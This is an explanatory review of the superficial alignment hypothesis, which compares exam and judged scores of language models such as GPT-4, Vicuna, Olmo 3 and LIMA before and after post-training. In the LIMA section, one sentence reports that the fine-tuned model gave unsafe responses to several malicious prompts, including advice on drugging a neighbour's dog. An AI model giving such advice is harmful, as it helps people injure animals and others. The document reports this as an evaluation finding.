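# The superficial alignment hypothesis as an explanation for stable multiple-choice scores after post-training

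## The hypothesis and the two kinds of score it has to explain

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, holds that a large language model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in the first and longest phase of training, when it learns to predict text. According to the hypothesis, the later training that turns the model into an assistant mainly teaches it a format and a style. This offers an explanation for why people and automated judges often rate a model's responses much more highly after the later training, while its scores on multiple-choice exams hardly change.

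Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported a case of this kind. They took LLaMA-7B, a model that Meta had trained only to predict text, trained it further on about 3,000 selected conversations, and called the result Vicuna-7B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which OpenAI's model GPT-4 marks each response out of ten, the average rose from 2.74 to 5.95. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the share of correct answers went from 35.2% to 37.3%. Random guessing among MMLU's four options would earn 25%, so by this measure the model knew rather little before the extra training and rather little after it, and yet the judge's mark doubled. (Versions of Vicuna that the same team trained on far more conversations did gain on MMLU, so a flat exam score is not a fixed rule even within this one experiment.)

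### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Repeating that step produces a response one token at a time.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the text so far looks like a worksheet. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of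 general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, then in a shorter run on long documents.

Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written responses to example prompts. This stage keeps pretraining's next-token prediction objective and changes only the data.

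Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a separate scoring model, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The comparisons need not come from people. Ettinger and colleagues had a large model write the preferred response and a very small model write the rejected one for many of their pairs, and asked a GPT model to judge others. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which is also the usual way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

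Olmo 3's middle training stage, which uses 100 billion tokens, deliberately includes instructions with responses and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so the base model has been trained on the assistant's format before post-training begins. Where pretraining ends is partly a matter of convention, and a hypothesis that credits pretraining with nearly everything becomes easier to satisfy as developers move more assistant-like text into pretraining.

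### Three claims in one hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the hypothesis its name and standard wording. It says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has learnt to continue every kind of document in its training data, from forum arguments to recipes to computer code, and a helpful reply to a question is one kind among many. On this view, post-training teaches the model to keep to that kind, which is the "subdistribution" in the quotation. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples.

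*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into three claims, which is useful because one can be false while the others are true.

One claim of the hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. This claim would be false if fine-tuning could teach a model to use facts that were not in its pretraining text, such as facts about events after the text was collected. A model might learn such facts without getting any better at reasoning.

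Another claim is that post-training teaches no new capability. The natural test is a skill such as solving maths problems, where the model may already have every fact it needs and the question is whether it can combine them. The claim could therefore be false even if post-training added no facts.

The last claim, that few examples suffice, is Zhou and colleagues' corollary, and it is the least closely tied to the others. Even if post-training only brings out abilities the model already has, which researchers call elicitation, it might take a million examples to do so reliably. Current practice does not obviously support the claim, since the fine-tuning stage of the Olmo 3 chat models used about 2.15 million prompts. That does not refute it, because developers may use more data than they need, or may be training for things Zhou and colleagues did not test.

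Raghavendra and colleagues state the hypothesis more strictly than Zhou and colleagues did in 2023. They say that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and that a few examples *saturate* performance on a task, where the original says only that they tune a model "sufficiently". Both changes make the hypothesis easier to refute, so an experiment that refutes the stricter version may not refute the 2023 version.

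The hypothesis's vocabulary poses a deeper difficulty. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definitions. They argue that supporters have therefore offered quite different sorts of evidence (that a few training examples are enough, or changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt with no training), while critics have read "capability" in a way that suits their objections. The complaint seems fair. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of twenty before post-training and in eighteen out of twenty afterwards, a defender can say that training elicited a capability the model already had. A critic can reply that a student who succeeds once in twenty attempts cannot do the problems, and the 2023 wording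 does not settle which of them is right.

### How a multiple-choice score comes about

Zheng and colleagues print an MMLU question that will serve as an example. It asks what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply will increase (A), decrease (B), or be unaffected (C), or that the discount rate would be affected (D). The correct answer is A.

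The most common way to score a base model on such a question does not ask it to write anything. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the steps as their widely used evaluation library carries them out. The program takes the prompt x and attaches one of the options, y, to the end of it. It runs the model over the combined text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option. It adds up the logarithms:

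log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

It does the same for every other option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions for which that answer matches the answer key.

What the program attaches varies. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The prompt can list all the options with letters, so that the program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". It can leave the options out, so that the program compares the probabilities of the full texts ("the money supply will increase" and so on) as continuations of the bare question. Or it can list the options without letters and still compare the full texts. With full texts, short options win too often because each additional token lowers the total, so evaluators commonly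 divide by the option's length.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether the test compares the full texts of the answers or only their letters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% with full texts and 72.4% with letters. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is about chance. To choose a letter, a model must match it to an answer listed earlier in the prompt, and it can fail at this even when it assigns the correct text a higher probability than the wrong ones. Scores from before and after post-training are therefore comparable only if both use the same format. Even then, a model that has trouble with lettered options could score higher after post-training without learning any new facts.

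Evaluators reduce this trouble with a few-shot prompt, which places several solved questions (usually five for MMLU) before the real one. Qian and colleagues explain that they do this because a base model has difficulty inferring the task from a short prompt alone. The solved questions supply the format that post-training would otherwise have to teach. If the hypothesis is right that post-training teaches only format, it should do little to raise the score of a model that already has five examples in its prompt.

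The other method lets the model write its answer, and then a program searches the text for the chosen option. Evaluators often have no alternative, since many companies do not disclose their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, uses option probabilities for models with published weights and written answers for the rest. The two methods can give different scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that comparing probabilities prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it answers, but also avoids the need to extract a letter from prose. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the base model LLaMA-13B replied, correctly, that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply. A program searching for an option letter would mark this reply wrong because it contains none, but would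 mark it right once post-training had taught the model to begin with "(A)".

### Exact-match and judged scores

Questions with a short answer but no list of options need an exact-match score. The model writes out a response, usually after a few-shot prompt that shows the expected layout. A program finds the final answer with a search pattern, removes differences such as capital letters or currency signs, and compares the result with the reference answer. Biderman and colleagues call this a highly imperfect solution, because models lay out their answers differently and no single pattern suits them all. A low score can mean wrong arithmetic or an unexpected layout. Because the program ignores everything except the final answer, better prose does not raise the score once a model has learnt the layout.

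A judged score is based on the whole response. Zheng and colleagues describe two main forms. In single-answer grading, the judge marks one response. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt or declares a tie, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge may be a person, but human ratings are slow and expensive, so most published comparisons use another language model with written instructions. The judge also receives a reference solution for some maths questions, but there is generally no answer key, because a request for a travel blog post, for example, has no single correct answer.

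LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, which Zheng and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations, both answered the exam question about bonds correctly. Zheng and colleagues then asked each model for three examples of how bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated, in three slightly different versions, that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna, and most readers would too.

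Five benchmarks recur in the evidence:

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | Multiple-choice score |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words, each with one numerical answer | Exact-match score |
| MT-Bench | 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing and coding | Judged score: average mark out of ten |
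| AlpacaEval | Single instructions of the kind people give to chatbots | Judged score: win rate against a reference model; the "LC" version corrects for length |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models | Judged score: win rate against a reference model |

### The explanation under test

Post-training changes how a model responds, so that it addresses the request, keeps to it, organizes its answer and stops when it has finished. A judge reads the whole response, so these changes raise the judged score. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model chooses, and so on what the model knows, which according to the hypothesis is already settled in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues interpret their own result in much the same way, saying that the small set of conversations quickly taught the model a style that GPT-4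 prefers but could not significantly improve its MMLU score.

The rise in judged scores is less surprising than the stability of multiple-choice scores. Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between responses, and a judged score is a tally of such comparisons or something close to it, so a rise is roughly what the training aims at. Most of the explanation concerns why multiple-choice scores stay flat.

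The explanation works only if the hypothesis is true, at least for the knowledge and skills that the exam tests. It doesn't depend on the claim that few examples suffice, because a million examples of style would change an exam score as little as a thousand would. Researchers can test the rest of the hypothesis by looking for cases where post-training raises scores that don't depend on style. The pattern also has to be real, because there is less to explain if exam scores change after post-training. Researchers can check this by scoring the same model before and after post-training, with the same prompt and scoring method, on more than one exam.

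Even if the hypothesis is true and the pattern is real, that would not quite show that one explains the other. Three thousand chat conversations probably contain little about most of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the score of a model trained on them would stay flat whether or not post-training can teach new knowledge.

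## Scores of the same model before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training has little effect on exam scores comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The exams included the LSAT (used for admission to American law schools), Advanced Placement (AP) papers for school pupils, and three tests for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

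OpenAI's prompts make this a fair test of the base model, because both versions were given examples of the answer format and could reason in writing before choosing. Each prompt opened with solved questions from a similar exam, each with a written explanation followed by a lettered answer. The model then wrote its own explanation and lettered answer for the new question in the same format.

### What lies behind GPT-4's average

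Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, by about 5.5 points on average. The last column below gives some of these changes as numbers of questions, using the exam lengths that OpenAI gives elsewhere in its report.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
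| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

The score changes on the GRE and SAT Writing are weak evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 better at quantitative reasoning and worse at writing. The ten-point gain on the GRE is four questions, and the fall on SAT Writing is three. The model also wrote its explanations with some randomness, and OpenAI ran most exams only once for the final score, so a second run of the same model might well have changed the score on a short exam by as much.

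A few of the changes are harder to attribute to chance. Correct answers on the two chemistry exams (AP Chemistry and the local round of the national olympiad) rose from 66 to 81 out of a combined 120. The medical test is long enough that a drop of 34 correct answers is probably not due to chance either. But some large changes would be expected by chance among 28 exams, and these were picked for their size, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

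OpenAI's average also counts every exam equally, so a maths contest with 25 questions weighs as much as the medical test with 1,080. The average still barely changes if every question counts equally instead, because the post-trained model got only seven fewer right out of 3,338.

GPT-4 is evidence for only half of the pattern, though, because OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions. Its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. OpenAI reports that people preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of a set of user prompts, but GPT-3.5 was also post-trained. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the post-training was meant to teach anything that the exams test.

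### LLaMA with more and more conversations

Zheng and colleagues measured both kinds of score on the same models. The comparison included six fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, among them their Vicuna trained on 3,000 conversations and two Alpaca models, which a Stanford group had trained on a different set of instructions. TruthfulQA, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test built around common falsehoods.

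| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 22% | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1% | 26% | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 32% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, more data | 184 million | 44.1% | 30% | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1% | 32% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0% | 26% | 2.61 |
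| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1% | 30% | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1% | 35% | 6.39 |

The Vicuna model trained on 4.8 million tokens fits the expected pattern, but the pattern reversed as the data grew to 370 million tokens. MMLU rose by almost ten points and MT-Bench by only 0.05, so about 1% of the data had produced nearly all the improvement in GPT-4's ratings. Zheng and colleagues say that the MMLU gain grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. This is in tension with their introduction, where they write that benchmarks like MMLU cannot effectively distinguish aligned models from base models.

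LLaMA-7B's 11.9-point gain could have come from learning to handle lettered options, as a defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis might argue, or from learning new facts about subjects such as history and law, and these scores are not enough to tell which. The model started only ten points above chance, so it may have had trouble with the format. LLaMA-13B started at 47.0% and gained 5.1 points from the same 370 million tokens of conversation, which fits the format explanation if the weaker model had more trouble with lettered options. But the weaker model also had more facts left to learn, and the conversations contain plenty of them.

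Alpaca-7B and the small Vicuna-7B make a cleaner comparison because they were fine-tuned on almost the same number of tokens. Alpaca gained more on MMLU, and Vicuna gained much more on MT-Bench. So the content of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its quantity, and data that improves a judge's ratings does not necessarily improve exam scores as much.

Not all multiple-choice scores stay stable after post-training. The same 3,000 conversations that barely changed the MMLU score raised the TruthfulQA score by ten points. The hypothesis can explain this fairly easily, because the base model's training data contains both popular falsehoods and their corrections, and post-training could teach the model to imitate careful writing. If so, TruthfulQA partly measures which style of writing the model imitates, even though it is a multiple-choice test.

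### Olmo 3 stage by stage

LLaMA and Vicuna date from 2023, and developers now use several stages of post-training and far more data. Testing each stage requires a copy of the model from the end of that stage, and few developers publish these copies. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines six open base models and uses such copies to follow three of them, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, from stage to stage.

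Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the chat version of Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The benchmarks include GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science; MATH, a set of competition problems; and PopQA, a set of questions with short factual answers.

| Test | Kind of score | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
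|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| MATH | Exact-match | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| PopQA | Short factual answer | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (LC) | Judged | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The table has no column for the base models because Ettinger and colleagues tested those with a separate suite, so the scores would not be comparable. The model in the SFT column also differs considerably from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the 7B chat model began its fine-tuning from a version that had already trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. The table can therefore show only how preference tuning and reinforcement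 learning affect a model that already writes like an assistant.

DPO produced the pattern the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts on two of the tests. The smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate doubled while its MMLU score rose by two points, and the larger model gained 27.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2.9 on MMLU. But the same stage raised GPQA scores by 7.9 and 6.6 points, and MATH scores by 14.5 and 12.2. A more pleasant style does not make the answer to a competition problem correct. Better layout could help a scoring program find the answer, but it seems unlikely to explain such large gains in models already fine-tuned on millions of examples.

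Reinforcement learning then raised the score on MATH, which is graded by exact match, by about another seven points at both sizes, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, which is graded by a judge, by 2.4 points at 7B and 9.9 at 32B. MMLU did not change at 7B and fell by one point at 32B. MMLU is by far the steadiest test in the table throughout post-training, but GPQA, which is also multiple-choice, is not steady.

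PopQA scores rose with DPO and fell with reinforcement learning, and in the 7B model they ended below where they started. However, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the long answers of the same 7B checkpoints and found that factual reliability improved. DPO increased both the number of claims supported by the evidence and the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning increased the share of claims that were supported. The final model may decline to answer, or hedge, where the previous checkpoint would have guessed. That would lower its PopQA score without any loss of knowledge, but neither set of results shows whether this happened.

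### Which data moves which score

Each Olmo 3 stage changes both the training method and the data, so its scores do not separate the effects of the two. In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues held the method fixed. They fine-tuned the older OLMo 2 on a basic mixture of examples, then on the same mixture plus one extra kind of data at a time.

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MATH | AlpacaEval |
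|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 50.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| With WildChat (people's conversations with a chatbot) | 51.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| With maths | 49.9 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| With science | 53.4 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

Chat data more than tripled the judged score but barely changed the maths score, while maths data doubled the maths score and left the judged score unchanged. MMLU stayed between 49.9 and 53.4 across all nine mixtures and was highest with science data. These results are some of the best support for the pattern because the comparison keeps the model and method the same. They also show that developers who add only chat data should expect to improve mainly chat.

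Preference tuning on its own gives a similar result. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) starts from the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B and applies DPO with eight preference datasets. With five solved examples in the prompt, MMLU was 60.6% before DPO and between 60.6% and 61.9% after. TruthfulQA and MATH rose with every dataset, TruthfulQA from 48.6% to as much as 58.2% and MATH from 7.6% to between 9.0% and 15.6%. The MATH prompt included four solved examples, so the model did not have to learn the expected layout from DPO.

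Scores on variants of MMLU can change more than this. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports scores for a newer open model at the end of its middle training stage, after fine-tuning, and after APO, a form of preference tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam with more options, the score rose from 50.4% to 50.7% and then to 57.3%. On MMLU-Redux, a version with corrected questions, it rose from 66.8% to 73.2% and then to 75.5%. The developers describe the gains from fine-tuning on both exams as marginal, but the 6.4-point gain on MMLU-Redux is too large for that description. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, the score rose from 47 to 70.

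The harder questions on MMLU-Pro cannot fully explain EngGPT2's rise on that exam. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that scores on the same exam barely changed under DPO, starting at 25.9% and finishing no higher than 27.8%. EngGPT2's post-training evidently improved its step-by-step reasoning, which may have raised its exam scores. If so, MMLU-Pro scores would rise for developers who train for reasoning but stay flat for those who train mainly for conversation.

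### Answers that flip

Every score so far is an average over questions, so a model that loses a hundred correct answers and gains a different hundred keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question, for almost 30 combinations of model and training across 12 benchmarks. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and calls the opposite change backward transfer. Here, these are called answers lost and answers gained.

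Guessing creates flips too, so the team subtracts an estimate of them. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks at random among *k* options. With four options, every three wrong guesses imply about one lucky one, so a model with accuracy *a* has a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) right by luck. The estimate of answers lost through chance is that share multiplied by the share of wrong answers after training:

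chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

For a model that scores 70% both times on four options, this gives 10% × 30%, or 3% of all questions. The formula assumes that whether the model guesses on a question before post-training is independent of whether it guesses on it afterwards. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, a lucky answer turns wrong three times in four, and chance losses would be 10% × 75%, or 7.5%. The corrected figures probably still include some flips due to luck, particularly for weaker models.

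With that caution, the figures for two instruction-tuned models are as follows, as percentages of all questions in each group.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: lost | Qwen2.5 7B: gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Maths | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
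| All groups | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The team estimated that Llama 3.1 8B answered 54.5% of the questions correctly without guessing before instruction tuning and 55.1% after it. Comparing only the overall scores would show almost no change, but more than a fifth of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even after correcting for guessing.

INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model, gives a rough idea of the background noise. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% relative to the model it started from, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training changed very little. Smaller models guess more often and would have more noise, but 10.8% is much larger than 1.3%.

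A larger difficulty is that the prompts differed between models. Harmon and colleagues let the post-trained models reason in writing before they answered. The base models could do the same on most benchmarks, after seeing some solved examples, but they had to answer MMLU questions directly. The maths group consists largely of MMLU questions, so part of its gain may come from the written reasoning. The culture group's name is too broad, since the group contains only one task about sport and one about film recommendations.

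Harmon and colleagues do not claim that a model lost a fact each time it lost a correct answer. The model may still hold the fact and fail to produce it under the new prompt, and they attribute much of what the models gained to better use of existing knowledge. The flips therefore do not refute the hypothesis, but they undermine an inference often used to support it, that a flat average means post-training left the model's knowledge unchanged. GPT-4's averages of 73.7% and 74.0% could conceal a similar exchange of answers.

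### When exam scores fall

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported an early case of scores falling after RLHF. It described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, but RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. The team greatly reduced them by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so that the model continued to train on next-token prediction over general text. This did not make the responses less popular.

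Supervised fine-tuning can also lower the score when the data is unsuitable. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on one instruction dataset at a time. Most datasets raised its MMLU score or left it about the same, but one lowered it by roughly twelve points.

Harmon and colleagues list later studies in which MMLU scores fell by about two points when preference tuning followed fine-tuning, and by about ten points when researchers fine-tuned a model on a series of tasks. Their own measurements of widely used chat models found smaller losses. The severe losses were mostly in specialised models. OpenMath2, an 8B model trained on maths problems, fell from 54.5% to 21.1% across all groups of questions, on the measure that removes lucky guesses. A 7B model trained to reason about code fell from 62.4% to 46.5%.

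When the team read individual responses from such models, they found code models that put the answer inside a Python program, and others that gave a number instead of the required letter. A scoring program marks both wrong. In a related test, models with extra training on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given a bare question in chat format, but much less when the prompt included solved examples. A large fall in score can therefore come from a change of format, which is the kind of change the hypothesis attributes to post-training.

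### How far the pattern holds

Multiple-choice scores often stay stable after post-training, but under narrower conditions than usually described. They are most stable on MMLU when the base model already scores well above chance, the prompt includes solved examples, and the post-training consists mostly of conversations or preferences. Scores tend to rise when the base model is weak, when developers use far more data or train for reasoning, and on exams such as GPQA where working through a problem helps. They fall after narrow training, or when the model stops answering in the format the scoring program requires. Post-training does not always raise judged scores, as the last stage of Olmo 3 shows.

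MMLU depends heavily on recall, so its stable scores fit the claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, although the flipped answers make this evidence weaker than the averages suggest. The claim that post-training adds no new capability is harder to defend, because the preference tuning that barely moved Olmo 3's MMLU score raised its MATH score by more than twelve points. Defenders of that claim would have to count the gain as elicitation of a capability the model already had.

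## Cheap adaptation experiments: LIMA and URIAL

In the fine-tuning stage alone, Olmo 3's chat models trained on about 2.15 million prompts, enough text to teach new facts and skills as well as a new style. Scores from before and after training can't easily separate these effects. Adapting a base model with very little text can separate them better, because a model can't learn much from a thousand examples, or from three, except how to respond. Two experiments from 2023 took this approach. Zhou and colleagues introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis with LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a fine-tuned model. URIAL is a prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant without any training.

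### A thousand examples in one voice

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no preference tuning. The examples totaled roughly 750,000 tokens. Four hundred examples came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit fiction forum, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200.

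LIMA selected its training responses for style as well as quality. It took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, but dropped any that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The responses written specifically for the dataset usually acknowledged the question before answering it. The resulting examples covered many subjects in a similar style, which makes them suitable training data if post-training only has to teach style.

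The team trained the model on the examples in many passes. They chose the final version by hand from copies saved between the fifth and tenth pass, using 50 separate prompts, because the usual measure of prediction error did not track response quality. So human judgement influenced which version was evaluated.

To test LIMA, the team collected 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of researchers on the team. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had been in close contact before writing their prompts, so the test may resemble the training examples more than real users' requests would. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response to each prompt with another model's, and could say that neither was significantly better. The other models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, OpenAI's DaVinci003 (an earlier model trained with RLHF), and a version of Alpaca the team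 made by fine-tuning the same 65B LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The last column below excludes ties.

| LIMA against | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other preferred | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |

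Zhou and colleagues emphasise that people found LIMA's response equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58% and to DaVinci003's in 65%. Those figures count ties in LIMA's favour. When the crowd workers had a preference, they chose GPT-4 about three times in four. That is respectable for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but some way from parity. When GPT-4 was the judge, the trends were similar, and it preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time.

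Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model constant. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 might mean that 1,000 good examples work better than RLHF, or that LLaMA was the better base model. GPT-4's win over LIMA is equally hard to explain, since OpenAI's pretraining and post-training both differed from the LIMA team's. The Alpaca comparison shows that a small dataset can beat one 52 times its size. But Alpaca's examples, which an older OpenAI model wrote, include wrong answers and empty responses, so LIMA's win may reflect Alpaca's faults as much as how little data a model needs.

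The team also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them with another model's. They rated 50% as excellent, 38% as meeting the prompt's requirements and 12% as failures. Most of those prompts had a training example in a related format, so the team collected 20 that did not. The results were only slightly worse, with 45% excellent and 20% failures. LIMA did worse on safety. With 13 examples of careful refusals in its training data, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it advised one user on drugging a neighbour's dog.

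### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out what made the examples effective, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded the helpfulness of its responses from one to six.

LIMA tested the effect of prompt diversity by comparing a model trained on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources have good responses, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. LIMA acknowledges that the two sites also differ in other ways, so diversity may not fully explain the result.

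To test the effect of data quality, LIMA compared training on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the average grade by about half a point. The filters removed answers in an unsuitable style as well as poor answers, so the gain could come from better content, a more consistent voice, or both. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the voice could account for much of it.

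Zhou and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples until they had 16 times as many, but the grade did not improve. They concluded that more examples help only if the prompts also become more varied.

That plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge's scores can level off while a model keeps improving in other ways. For example, Zheng and colleagues' Vicuna-7B kept gaining on MMLU after its MT-Bench score levelled off. The LIMA team's smaller models might have shown a similar improvement on a test like MMLU.

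A further experiment tested whether LIMA could hold a conversation, although each of its 1,000 training examples contained only one exchange. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, while failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model from scratch how to keep track of a conversation, so they took the improvement as a sign that the base model already had this ability. With only ten conversations in each condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

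### What a small dataset can show

The argument from LIMA to the hypothesis starts with the variety of the test prompts. LIMA wrote a recipe for shakshuka, and a stand-up routine about a Californian electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin. Its thousand fine-tuning examples could cover only a tiny part of the knowledge such responses require, so nearly all of that knowledge must have come from pretraining, the model's only other source of information.

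This reasoning is sound for the facts in LIMA's responses, but it doesn't show that post-training in general can't add knowledge or ability. LIMA shows that a little post-training is enough to reach a certain standard of response, while the hypothesis covers all post-training, including runs thousands of times larger.

The evaluation standard also matters, because a small dataset can be enough to please a judge while leaving an ability untrained. The prompts Zhou and colleagues describe mostly ask for advice, plans, explanations and creative writing. A clear and friendly response to such a prompt can do well without difficult reasoning. A long calculation or a working program would be a harder test, because a single mistake can make the whole response useless.

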